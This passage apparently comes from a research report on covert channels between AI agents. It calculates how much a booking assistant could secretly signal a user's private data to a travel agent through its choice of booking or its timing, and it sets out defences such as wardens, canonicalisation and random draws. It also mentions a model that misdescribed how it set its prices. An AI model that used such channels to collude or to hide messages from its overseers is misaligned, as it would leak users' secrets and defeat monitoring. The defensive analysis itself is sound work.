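$$V(S \mid C) = \sum_{c} \max_{s} P(c \mid s)\,P(s) \;\leq\; \sum_{c} \max_{s} P(s) = M \cdot V(S)$$

The leakage is therefore at most $\log_2 M$. One booking can multiply the travel agent's chance of guessing a secret by at most 450. If the secret has a million equally likely values, the chance rises from one in a million to at most about one in 2,200.

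Counting messages is therefore safe by either measure, but estimating average leakage from past bookings could miss an assistant that signals about only a few users per thousand.

Min-entropy leakage has its own weakness, because it accounts for only a single guess. Smith describes a third program that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret, and it scores almost the same as the program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight. The third program gives away more to an observer who can guess several times. If a wrong guess triggers an alarm, the other program may be more dangerous, because the observer knows when it has the whole secret. Researchers have long disagreed about which measure is better, according to *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*.

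Neither measure captures how much harm a leak would do. Schroeder de Witt argues that an ordinary program has no basis for choosing one part of a customer's record over another, while a capable agent can pick out the most damaging fact. Two agents with similar knowledge of the world may also both recognise that fact without using any capacity to agree on it. A limit in bits then restricts harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender does not act strategically, the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact. The first two are hard to establish for language models trained on much the same text. The third is hard to meet when the most harmful fact is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a customer has a particular diagnosis, because the remaining capacity must then be below one bit.

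### Deciding which messages are equally good

The logarithm is simple to calculate, but someone first has to decide which messages to count. If a user asks for "somewhere nice next month", the assistant might book 12 March because the weather is usually good, because the hotel is quiet that week, or as a signal to the travel agent. The booking looks the same in each case, and only the assistant has access to its reasons. Asking it may not reveal them, since the pricing experiments included a model that misdescribed how it set its prices.

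Pandey and colleagues constructed two senders of incident reports that an auditor cannot tell apart, even if the auditor sees every message and knows the correct route for every incident. Each incident belongs on one of 16 routes. Both senders get every route right, and for each route they send the same messages with the same frequencies. The first sender reveals only the route, which takes 4 bits. The second reveals 5 bits because its messages also disclose a private yes-or-no fact. Counting the acceptable messages would have shown that the extra bit was available, since each route has two.

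The safest approach is to count every message that the checking program would allow, which requires no judgement about reasons. The resulting 8.8 bits include information that the travel agent is supposed to receive, such as the arrival date, so they overstate the covert part. If the program also enforces the user's request, the analyst can use the smaller counts in the table above.

Relying on a reviewer's opinion of the best booking is riskier. A reviewer who thinks 12 March was clearly the best date may wrongly conclude that the assistant had no choice, even though they would also have accepted 19 March with a reasonable explanation. The count should include every booking the reviewer would have accepted.

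Where the task has a single correct answer, the analyst can calculate a much lower limit. Suppose the correct message depends only on the request, and the assistant sends a different one with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $R$ be the request and $N$ the private data that the task does not need. Pandey and colleagues show that a protocol with $K$ possible messages then reveals at most

$$I(N; C \mid R) \leq h_2(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log_2 (K-1)$$

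bits about the private data, where $h_2(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. For the 450 possible bookings and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.17 bits per message instead of 8.8.

In their experiment, a small language model sorted incidents into the 16 routes, and a program reduced each message to the route alone. With an error rate of 1.4%, a message could reveal at most 0.028 bits about a private fact that was equally likely to be true or false. A receiver could guess that fact correctly at most 51.4% of the time, even with a secret key shared with the sender. To use this result, the analyst has to know the correct answers and measure the actual sender's error rate.

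Many agent tasks have no single correct answer. Tailor proves that if $M$ valid alternatives remain, colluding agents can convey $\log_2 M$ bits by choosing among them. Agents can therefore reach the limit. Narrowing the syntax does not help if it leaves the same number of alternatives.

Tailor's tests on open models fit this result. A program that tried to infer the agents' hidden information beat simple guessing by about 35 percentage points in negotiation and planning tasks, but by only about 2 points in summarisation. Booking a trip is closer to planning. If dozens of hotels would suit the user equally well, the assistant can pick any of them unless the user narrows the request or a program applies a rule for choosing.

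## Bounding what timing can carry

The bounds so far leave out the send time of each booking, which the matrix listed as a potential timing channel. An assistant that may pause for any number of seconds has unlimited options for each message, so counting options alone cannot bound this channel. But longer pauses leave time for fewer messages, so analysts usually measure timing channels in bits per second.

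### Signals that take different amounts of time

Suppose a receiver always gets the same reply, but a sender chooses whether it arrives after one second or two. *Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) uses the term "simple timing channel" for a case like this, where there is no noise and the sender can choose each delay freely.

The capacity depends on how many sequences of one-second and two-second delays fill exactly $n$ seconds. One second allows one sequence, two seconds allow two, three allow three and four allow five. Each count is the sum of the previous two, because every sequence ends in a one-second or a two-second delay. Ten seconds allow 89 sequences, or 6.5 bits, and a minute allows about 2.5 trillion, or 41.2 bits. Over long periods the count grows by a factor of 1.618 per second, so the capacity is $\log_2 1.618$, or about 0.69 bits per second.

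Shannon's 1948 paper gave the general rule. If the possible delays are $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, the capacity is $C = \log_2 x$, where $x$ is the largest root of

$$x^{-t_1} + x^{-t_2} + \cdots + x^{-t_n} = 1$$

For delays of one and two seconds, this becomes $x^2 = x + 1$, whose largest root is $(1+\sqrt{5})/2$, or about 1.618. Millen applied the rule to covert channels in 1989. Moskowitz and Miller later corrected Shannon's definition of capacity, because the definition fails for some sets of delays. For example, delays of two and four seconds can never add up to an odd number of seconds.

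An analyst who considers only two durations may underestimate a timing channel's capacity. Moskowitz and Miller re-examined a database in which one user could lengthen another's update from four milliseconds to five. With only those two durations, the capacity is 223 bits per second. If the first user can also lengthen the update further, in steps of one millisecond, the capacity rises to 465 bits per second.

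The higher figure comes from a shortcut. If the shortest delay is $a$ and the sender can extend it by any multiple of $d$, the capacity is at most $\log_2 x$, where $x^{-a} + x^{-d} = 1$ (for $a \neq d$). Suppose the booking assistant must wait at least ten seconds between requests, and the travel agent can measure time to the nearest second. The limit is then 0.26 bits per second, or about 16 bits per minute. A clock ten times as precise would raise it only to 0.49 bits per second.

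The equation can also include message contents by counting each delay 450 times, once for each possible booking. The table compares an assistant that sends bookings continuously with one that sends only a few, again with times measured to the second.

| Pattern of bookings | Values alone | Timing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, at least ten seconds apart | 0.88 bits per second | 0.26 bits per second | 0.98 bits per second |
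| One in an eight-hour day | 8.8 bits | 14.8 bits | 23.6 bits |
| Ten in an eight-hour day | 88 bits | 126 bits | 214 bits |

Timing adds little for an assistant that sends continuously, because a longer pause takes up time in which it could have sent another booking carrying 8.8 bits. Most users need only a few bookings, though, so the assistant loses almost nothing by waiting. It can send a single booking at any of 28,800 seconds in the day, so the send time can carry more than the booking's three fields combined. Even a reassuringly low limit in bits per second can therefore let each message carry a lot.

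### Noise lowers the capacity but rarely removes it

Around 1976, a security specialist for the Multics operating system told a colleague that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. Van Vleck (1990) recalls in *Timing Channels* that the colleague returned a few days later with two programs that communicated at teletype speed using only delays.

Moskowitz and Miller use a chess program on a shared computer to illustrate how noise reduces a timing channel's capacity. The program responds in one millisecond if one person is playing and in two if several are. Someone could signal by playing or not playing, but other players slow the program down too. If others are playing half the time, at random, the capacity falls from 0.69 to 0.18 bits per millisecond. If they are playing 90% of the time, it falls to 0.028, which is still 28 bits per second.

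The equation for noiseless channels does not apply here. The capacity of a noisy timing channel is the highest achievable ratio of information to time:

$$C = \max \frac{I(X;Y)}{E(T)}$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information between what the sender does and what the receiver observes, and $E(T)$ is the average time per signal. Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, had used this approach for a system whose response time varies by chance. The ratio is zero only if the sender's actions have no effect on the probability of anything the receiver observes.

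Random delays with a fixed maximum do not prevent error-free communication. *Zero-Error Capacity of a Class of Timing Channels* (2013) considers a system that delays each message by a random whole number of time slots, up to a fixed maximum. With one-second slots, at most one message per slot and a maximum delay of one second, the error-free capacity is again 0.69 bits per second. With delays of up to a minute, it is still about 0.07 bits per second, or roughly 260 bits per hour. The capacity approaches zero only as the maximum delay grows without limit.

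### Wray's two clocks

Gligor classes a channel as a timing channel if it depends on a common time reference. In *An analysis of covert timing channels*, Wray (1991) questioned the division between storage and timing channels and proposed a model for channels that have features of both. In this model, a timing channel needs two clocks. A clock can be any series of events that the receiver observes, and the sender signals by changing the pace of one clock relative to the other.

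The travel agent's two clocks might be the assistant's bookings and an ordinary clock on the agent's computer. A steady stream of bookings from other customers could replace the ordinary clock, so denying a receiver access to the time of day may not close the channel.

The disk-arm channel is the classic case that fits neither category. One program's requests move the arm of a shared disk, and the arm's position determines which of another program's two requests finishes first. The position is a stored value, and the second program only has to notice the order, so by Gligor's test this is a storage channel. But the order results from a difference between two delays, so each request acts as a clock for the other. The same ambiguity arises when an agent sends two requests to a shared service and sees which answer comes back first. The number of possible orders limits how much information the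 order can carry, but the agent may also be able to measure the time between the answers, which needs a separate bound.

### Queues and deliberate delays

Requests to a shared service often wait in a queue, which disturbs their timing. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) calculates how much information that timing can still carry. In its model, the sender chooses when to submit each request, a server handles requests one at a time, and the receiver sees only when each one finishes.

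They proved that the capacity is lowest when service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are quick and a few take very long. It is then $1/e$ nats per average service time, which is about 0.53 bits. Letting the sender see when requests finish does not increase this figure. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the server can handle $\mu$ per second, the capacity is

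$$C(\lambda) = \lambda \log_2 \frac{\mu}{\lambda}$$

bits per second. This is highest when requests arrive at about 37% of the rate the server can handle. At higher rates, a backlog builds up and obscures when the requests arrived. A service that takes ten seconds on average could carry about 190 bits per hour this way.

Any distribution with the same average lets through at least as much as the exponential, so 0.53 bits is not an upper limit for every queue. *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* (2017) gives a condition under which feedback increases the capacity for other distributions.

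Two users can signal through a queue without exchanging messages. *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers* (2017) calculates a capacity of 0.8114 bits per time slot for two users of a scheduler that serves requests in order of arrival. This could apply to two agents that use the same search tool.

A defender can also delay messages on purpose. *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2000) showed that a sender can still maintain a positive rate against a server that does this. If the average added delay equals the average service time, the guaranteed rate falls by half.

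Giles and Hajek (2002), in *An information-theoretic and game-theoretic study of timing channels*, treated the sender and the defender, whom they call a jammer, as opponents in a game. The sender times its messages to get as much information through as possible, and the jammer delays them to let through as little as possible. The jammer must stay within a limit on the longest delay, the average delay or the number of messages waiting. When the limit is on the longest delay and messages can leave at any moment, the game has a saddle point, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The rate at that point is the channel's capacity. The delay users will tolerate therefore determines how far jamming can reduce the leak, even against a sender that knows the jammer's strategy.

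Giles and Hajek found that jammers performed well when they released messages in batches at regular intervals, but the number of messages in a batch can still carry information. If a program releases bookings once a minute, with at most three per batch, the four possible counts can carry two bits per minute. The count can carry far more on faster links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calculates that a data-centre link could carry up to 625,000 small packets in a ten-millisecond window. The packet count could then convey about 19 bits per window, or roughly 1,900 bits per second.

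### How much noise agents add

Language models' response times vary widely. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same questions to several models every hour for five days. Llama-3.1-405B took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds to respond. The standard deviation was 135% of the average for Llama-3.1-70B and 37% for GPT-4o, but under 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a separate test, paying for OpenAI's priority service reduced GPT-4o's standard deviation from 26% to 16% of the average. These models are now old, but the results show that a designer cannot rely on this noise to limit a timing channel, because it differs so much between providers and a customer can pay to reduce it.

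Settings can change response times even more. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports that the median wait for GPT-5's first output was 0.9 to 1.8 seconds at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.3 to 52.6 seconds at the highest.

Timing also differs between the products built on the models. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the intervals between requests from six web agents. ChatGPT's intervals varied most, Claude's requests were fast and consistent, and Gemini's were slow but evenly spaced. An assistant that can schedule when a booking request is sent may avoid most of this noise, because the sending time no longer depends on when the model finishes.

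Repetition also reduces the effect of noise. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an observer could tell from a service's response times if another customer had recently sent matching text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the observer scored 0.81 with ten measurements of each case and 0.96 with twenty.

Agents can hold long conversations, and many at once. If noise reduced the timing channel's capacity to a hundredth of a bit per second, one conversation could still carry 36 bits per hour. A thousand parallel conversations between agents with access to the same data could carry 36,000 bits per hour.

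### What observers have learned from language-model services

Most measurements so far concern side channels. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted traffic from 28 language models and trained classifiers to recognise conversations about one sensitive topic. On a scale where guessing scores about 50%, timing alone scored 70% to 72% on average, depending on the classifier, and packet sizes alone scored 93% to 97%. Most of the leak therefore came from size, a signal that a restricted protocol with fixed-length messages would remove between the assistant and the travel agent. However, someone watching the network could still learn the topic from the traffic between the assistant and its model provider.

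Traffic can also reveal what kind of agent somebody uses, and an observer could learn something lasting about that person from it without reading any message. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used the timing and volume of encrypted traffic to identify which of 50 agents was in use, with 86.7% accuracy. They then tried to infer each simulated user's occupation from the agents that user relied on. Their top three guesses, out of 12 occupational groups, included the correct one 73.9% of the time for occupations that make more use of language models, and 58.9% of the time across all occupations. With the stated preferences of 49 real users, the figure was 69.1%. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

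Shared hardware also leaks information. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program on one graphics processor detected when a language model on another was generating text. It did so for nine out of ten requests in the final test.

Yan and Zhang's study comes closest to measuring capacity, because it estimates leakage in bits. Many services save their work from earlier requests and respond faster to a new request that begins the same way, so the response time can reveal what another customer wrote. Without a defence, an observer could identify a hidden word from 467 candidates in 92.4% of trials on the largest of three models and 6.2% on the smallest. In another test, the observer used only the order in which responses came back, much as in the disk-arm channel, and recovered between 67.6% and 81.8% of the hidden words.

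After Yan and Zhang added a defence that delays suspicious responses, they estimated that timing still leaked at most 0.06 bits per query. At that rate, an observer would need about 1,000 queries to learn a 64-bit secret. The estimate depends on the best classifier they tried, so a better one might extract more.

Deliberate signalling by agents has been studied less. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared several ways web agents can leak private data through their actions, and found that choices carried data more reliably than timing, because fluctuating response times disturbed the timing signal.

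No one appears to have published a measured capacity, in bits per second, for a timing channel between two language-model agents. The nearest result is in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, which tested a scripted sender in 20 trials. About a fifth of what the sender tried to convey got through when the monitor rounded the send times, and nothing did when it released messages at a fixed pace. These shares do not give a rate, and they come from a script, which may control its timing better or worse than a language model would. For now, a designer who needs a number has to use a limit calculated for a noiseless channel, such as 0.26 bits per second for bookings at least ten seconds apart. That limit holds however noisy the agents are, provided the travel agent cannot measure time more finely than the designer assumed.

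## Deciding how much leakage is acceptable

To judge whether a protocol with a bound such as 8.8 bits per booking is safe enough, someone has to decide how much leakage to tolerate. The US government published leakage limits for its own computers in the 1980s, but they suit long classified files better than the short facts an assistant knows about its user.

### The Orange Book limits

The US Department of Defense (1985) adopted the limits as part of its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book, which sorts computer systems into classes by how much security they provide. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three figures for the highest rate a channel can reach:

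- A rate above 100 bits per second is high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device printed them.
- A rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Any computer that holds data at several levels of secrecy has some slow channels built deep into its design, and reducing them could be very expensive.
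- For channels that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to audit their use wherever possible. Auditing need not slow the system down, and it gives administrators a way to detect a serious leak and respond.

The two lower figures depend on how much countermeasures degrade performance, not on how much harm a leak would do. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analysed a database in which fifteen users must all approve an update, so a user with access to secrets can signal by refusing. The system can obscure such signals by making each user sometimes refuse at random. By their formulas, a 10% refusal rate cuts the capacity from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest user then needs almost five attempts on average to make one update.

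The Orange Book required covert channel analysis only in its three highest classes. For class B2, developers had to search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum rate of each. They also had to make the channels auditable, report the rates of any they could not audit, and test whether their countermeasures worked. Class B3 added timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods, such as noninterference. The three rates were only recommendations, so a system could pass with a channel faster than 1 bit per second.

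Two channels in Secure Xenix show how the figures worked in practice. Gligor calculated that one, which used a shared table of files, could carry 47.6 bits per second and the other, which used a directory, could carry 0.5. Under the guideline, the first was too fast to accept without question but not "high". The second was acceptable, although administrators should have been able to audit it.

### What the 1993 guide added

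Gligor's guide turned the three figures into a procedure. Developers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where they can, reduce the rest to 1 bit per second or less where possible, audit any that remain above 0.1, and ignore anything slower. Gligor noted that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1, and that the right limits depend on what each system protects.

Two examples in the guide lead to very different limits. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits in size. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak one image in about 200 seconds, or up to 18 an hour. An hour's leakage would be less than 0.2% of the collection, and an auditor would probably notice a channel in use for that long. Gligor therefore considered this rate tolerable, although it is a hundred times the rate the Orange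 Book called high.

In the second example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that each stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving it exposed for most of the time it is in use. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a key would take at least as long as the key remained useful.

The acceptable rate also depends on who could receive the leaked information. Gligor thought that 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable in a system that held only Secret and Top Secret information and could not leak anything below the Secret level. Ease of detection also matters, because a spy may prefer a noisy channel to a clean one that auditors can monitor more reliably. Since designers and evaluators cannot know these circumstances in advance, Gligor wanted the people who approve a system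 for a particular site to set the limits.

### What became of the limits

The Orange Book was part of the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985). NIST lists the series as withdrawn on 1 January 2000 and keeps it for historical purposes only. The Common Criteria (1999), an international standard with seven evaluation levels (EAL1 to EAL7), replaced the Orange Book.

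The 1999 version of the Common Criteria required covert channel analysis only at EAL5 and above, for products with a policy on where information may flow. EAL5 required an informal search, and EAL6 and EAL7 a systematic one. Developers had to estimate each channel's worst-case capacity and describe how someone might exploit it, and evaluators then tested some of the results. The standard described EAL4 as the highest level that makers could probably afford to reach with an existing product line. Most products not designed for high security from the start therefore had little reason to undergo the analysis.

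The 1999 rules for this analysis set no maximum rate. The Common Criteria (2022) offers requirements to limit illicit flows of information, eliminate some or all of them, or monitor those above a certain capacity. Where a requirement needs a maximum capacity, the standard leaves a blank for whoever writes the product's security requirements to fill in. This is consistent with Gligor's view that the limit depends on the setting, but it also lets a supplier choose a figure that its product already meets. A protocol owner who adopts the standard's wording still has to justify the number they fill in.

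### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang objected to relying on capacity alone, because it describes the long run and a damaging message may be short. They illustrated this with a noiseless channel that carries one bit per signal but becomes slower with each use. The first signal takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending $n$ bits therefore takes $2^n - 1$ ticks, and the capacity is

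$$C = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0$$

The channel has a capacity of zero, yet it delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error. If each tick lasts a second, a yes-or-no answer gets through in one second, while a card number would take hundreds of millions of years. The zero capacity correctly reflects how impractical it is to send the long message, but it doesn't show that a short one can leak quickly.

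Their second example is a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards, which also has a capacity of zero. An assistant that books one room and never contacts the travel agent again is similar, because its average leak rate falls towards zero. Gligor called channels that transfer a fixed amount and then disappear "transient", and thought they needed analysis if they could leak a large volume of data, but even a small volume can be serious when the assistant has medical information.

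Moskowitz and Kang proposed the small message criterion, which says that a system's owner should specify the length of a short message in bits, the time it takes to send, and the accuracy with which it arrives. They intended the criterion to supplement capacity and expected owners to tighten it for more sensitive data, but they did not recommend any values. For the booking assistant, the criterion might be that no travel agent may receive 10 bits about a user within a year with more than 90% accuracy.

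### The old limits applied to user data

The table shows how long several kinds of secret would take to leak at the two lower Orange Book rates. The last column gives the minimum number of booking protocol messages needed to carry each secret using field values alone.

| Secret | Maximum size in bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 0.1 bits per second | Fewest bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
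| Yes-or-no diagnosis | 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 1 |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 13 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 2 |
| 16-digit card number | 53.2 | 53 seconds | 8.9 minutes | 7 |
| 64-bit encryption key | 64 | 64 seconds | 10.7 minutes | 8 |
| Compressed medical file of 10 kilobytes | 80,000 | 22 hours | 9.3 days | 9,077 |

These rates give much protection only to the medical file. A channel that the Orange Book would have accepted in most settings could leak a card number in under a minute. Even at 0.1 bits per second, the threshold for auditing, the leak would finish before most people read an alert.

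The booking protocol easily meets the old limits in ordinary use. One booking a day can carry an average of about 0.0001 bits per second through its field values, a thousandth of the auditing threshold. At that rate, the assistant could leak a diagnosis on the first day and any 16-digit number within a week. If it could also choose when to send each booking during an eight-hour day, it could leak the number in three days.

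A real card number could leak in fewer than seven bookings. The last digit is a check digit that anyone can calculate from the others, so at most 15 digits are unknown, and six bookings can carry those. The first digits identify the issuer, and a travel agent may already know the last four from a receipt. An analyst can safely overestimate a channel's capacity, but overestimating the size of a secret makes the leak look slower than it could be. The analyst should therefore count only what the recipient doesn't already know.

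For a yes-or-no fact, the accuracy of the message matters most. Suppose the user is equally likely to have a condition or not, and the owner wants to prevent the travel agent from guessing correctly more than 60% of the time. A 60% success rate requires a leak of at least $1 - h_2(0.6)$, or about 0.029 bits, so the owner can guarantee the target by keeping the total leak below that. Even a choice between two options can leak a full bit, so the owner has to remove the assistant's free choice, keep the diagnosis from the assistant, or rely on a measured error rate, as Pandey and colleagues' bound does.

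### Choosing what the limit covers

Agents often send only a few messages, so a protocol owner will usually do better to limit the total number of bits leaked than the rate. The owner then has to decide which messages count towards the total.

A limit per conversation is the easiest to enforce. The checking program sees every message in the conversation and can delete its count at the end, so nobody has to store a long record of the user's activity. The limit works well if the assistant can access a secret only during that conversation. Otherwise, the assistant can continue the leak in the next one. With a limit of 20 bits per conversation, it could leak any 16-digit number in three conversations.

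A limit per user matches the harm more closely, because a leaked diagnosis does the same damage whether it leaks over one conversation or twenty. To enforce the limit, a program must keep a permanent count across all the assistants that hold the user's data. The owner must also decide whether the allowance ever renews. Renewal makes sense for secrets that expire, and Gligor's encryption key suggests that the leak should take at least as long as the secret remains useful. For a card valid for four years, this rule would permit only about one booking every eight months. A diagnosis may remain sensitive for life, so any renewal eventually exposes it.

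When the rule is too strict for the task, it is better to keep the secret from the agent. Gligor suggested something similar for the satellite system, where the source of the images might be more sensitive than the images and might need separate processing by trusted software. In the booking example, a payment program could hold the card number and pay for the room without showing the assistant the number.

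With a limit per recipient, the owner can allow more leakage to recipients that already have a right to most of the information. A clinic's scheduling agent could have a higher limit than a travel agent, much as Gligor tolerated faster channels between Top Secret and Secret. The owner should count leakage separately for each pair of user and recipient, since a large travel company may handle thousands of legitimate bookings a day. However, recipients can share what they learn, and one company may operate several agents under different names. Ten cooperating recipients with a limit of 20 bits each could collect 200 bits about the same user. An owner who cannot rule this out also needs a limit on the total leaked about each user.

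None of these limits protects a secret that many agents know, such as the highest price a company has authorised all its booking assistants to pay, or a confidential file they can all read. If each of 10,000 assistants is allowed to leak 20 bits, together they can leak 200,000 bits, more than twice the size of the 10-kilobyte file in the table. Similarly, a thousand channels of 0.05 bits per second each fall below the Orange Book's auditing threshold, but together they can carry 50 bits per second. Gligor noted that the Orange Book neither required nor recommended considering such combinations. He advised adding up the rates of channels that operate in parallel when analysing the threat to a particular system.

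A single limit across all agents and sessions addresses this, but someone has to keep a central count, and a few busy assistants could use up everyone's allowance. A limit high enough for thousands of ordinary bookings would also be more than enough to leak one traveller's card number. The owner therefore still needs the limits for each user and recipient, and needs the overall limit only where the agents have a secret in common.

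## Removing free choice from messages

When a protocol's bound exceeds the limit its owner has set, the owner can reduce what the agent decides. Some decisions, such as the order of the fields in a form, matter only to a sender that wants to signal, so a program can make them instead without making the agent less useful. Other decisions, such as which of several suitable dates to book, are part of the reason for having an assistant.

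### Network wardens

Simmons's warden only reads the prisoners' letters, whereas an active warden also rewrites them. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) develops an active warden for a network firewall, where it must work at high speed and without human attention. The paper introduces minimal requisite fidelity, the degree of accuracy that users will accept and that still destroys covert communication, so the warden may change anything the receiver does not need.

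A warden can change a photograph only as much as human perception allows, and adding a little noise may be enough to destroy a hidden message. Noise would ruin a structured message, where one altered digit can send a packet to the wrong computer. Fisk and colleagues therefore used the specification of each network protocol to work out which parts of a message the receiver needs. Because a specification defines the meaning of every part, they had high assurance that a warden could completely eliminate certain covert channels. A Los Alamos National Laboratory team developing such wardens preferred them to detection because substantial damage may occur before anyone reacts to an alert.

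Wardens of this kind, also known as traffic normalisers, set unused parts of a message to zero and put other parts in a fixed order. In *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens*, Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues (2018) point out that normalisers can also slow down or damage legitimate traffic, especially when they apply many rules. Because the rules rarely change, two parties can also work out which ones a warden lacks and use a channel it leaves alone. Mazurczyk and colleagues proposed a warden that periodically reshuffles its active rules at random. In their experiments, this slowed covert transfers without using much more computing power than an ordinary warden.

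Reshuffling makes sense if applying every rule at once would be too slow, but a form with three fields needs so few rules that a program can apply all of them to every message. The program can also read the permitted values, write a new message from them and discard the original. This removes any hiding places in the original, so the designer doesn't have to search for them.

Zhao and colleagues also send structured output in blocks of equal size, so that length carries no information. Their gateway fills the unused space with random data. Filling it with zeros, as a normaliser does, seems safer, because an auditor can rule out a hidden message more easily in zeros than in random data.

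### Canonicalisation

Two messages can mean the same thing but look different, for example because they list the date in different places. Canonicalisation rewrites both into one fixed form. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) specifies how to do this for agents that attach evidence to the claims in their messages. The messages use JSON, a common text format for structured data, and follow a published standard that requires sorted field names and allows only one way to write each number or special character. Every timestamp has six decimal places. A signing service outside the agent's control sets the timestamp, the message's identifier and a random number that prevents replays, so the agent chooses none of them.

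Canonicalisation fails if two programs read the same text differently. For example, Ghosh notes that one widely used program reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, while another reads it as 127.0.0.1. If the checking program and the travel agent read a value differently, the assistant could send a value that had not been checked. Ghosh's remedy is to use only simple spellings that all the relevant programs read the same way. In tests, two separately written verifiers gave the same result on all 926 messages, and checking a message typically took about a millisecond.

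Ghosh designed the format to expose false claims, such as a report that a test passed when it did not. The results show that strict canonicalisation is practical and fast, but they do not measure covert leakage, which remains possible because an agent can still choose which evidence to attach.

The bound of 8.8 bits for the booking protocol already assumes a canonical form, because it counts only the values. If the assistant could also choose the order of the three fields, it could write each booking in six ways, which makes 2,700 possible messages, or 11.4 bits. Accepting two date formats would add another bit. A program can remove these options without any loss to the user.

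Sorting several bookings into a fixed order has a small drawback. The program must hold the first request until the assistant has finished the last one, and a room may sell out in the meantime.

### Coarser values and fewer fields

Minimal requisite fidelity also applies to the values. If the travel agent treats four-star and five-star hotels alike, the form doesn't need to distinguish them. Replacing the five ratings with two bands, up to three stars and four or five stars, reduces the number of possible bookings from 450 to 180 and the limit from 8.8 bits to 7.5. The FCC made a similar change when it replaced freely chosen bids with a short menu of increments.

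Sending coarser values limits a covert channel only if the receiver never needs the exact ones. A hotel, for example, has to know the day of arrival. If the assistant sent the week first and the day later, the two messages together would carry as much information as the original date.

The choice to leave an optional field blank, which counts as another value, is usually easier to remove. The owner can require every field and have the program enter a default where the user has no preference. If the assistant entered the default, it could still choose what to put there.

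### Rules and draws for equally good options

After these changes, several bookings may still suit the user equally well. A program can choose among them by a published rule, such as the lowest price and then the earliest date. The assistant cannot influence the result as long as someone else decides which bookings are acceptable and which factors the rule uses. If the assistant compiles the list, it can affect the result by leaving bookings out. The user therefore has to set the criteria, perhaps through a form that the assistant cannot edit.

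A fixed rule, such as taking the earliest date, can also make all the assistants compete for the same rooms. A public random draw spreads them out, but neither agent may choose the random number or repeat the draw until it likes the result. The program must also fix the list of options before anyone knows the number. Tailor takes random numbers from a public source on a schedule set in advance and ties them to the earlier conversation, so outsiders can check that the program used the right one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies a related principle to text by checking a model's output against a fixed random seed.

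A rule or a random draw can still leak private data if it depends on that data. If the program books the first free day in the user's calendar, the travel agent can infer that the user was busy on every earlier day in the range. A public draw among the free days also leaks information, because someone who knows the random number and the booked day can rule out some possible lists of free days. This is a side channel, and it remains even if the assistant is honest. The user can avoid it by naming a few acceptable days in advance, although the travel agent may still learn something if it sees that list.

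Cryptographers have studied the same problem in games. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) looked for a way to let people play poker over a network without two cheats sharing information about their hands. Encryption needs random numbers, and a player who picks them can use them to signal. Earlier work had proved that such signals can be impossible to detect, but Lepinski and colleagues found that a protocol can still prevent them.

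The protocol has two stages. The players generate all the randomness before anyone receives a card, so they have no secrets about the game to share yet. Once play begins, each player has exactly one valid message for each move, and the others stop the game if they receive anything else. The proof covers finite games in which everyone sees every move, and it requires the players to exchange sealed envelopes at the start. For the booking assistant, the equivalent precaution would be to make the random draw before the assistant reads the user's file.

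The protocol does not stop a player from signalling through a bet, because betting is part of poker. Lepinski and colleagues also leave out physical signals, such as coughing or the timing of a message. An assistant can likewise signal through its choice of hotel date, so an owner who wants to remove that signal has to take the decision away from the assistant.

In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues instead send all messages through a mediator that replaces the senders' randomness with its own. They compare this to an auction held by an Israeli health fund, in which the bidders sat in separate rooms and an auctioneer walked from one to the next. The mediator has to be honest, since it could otherwise pass messages between parties who want to collude.

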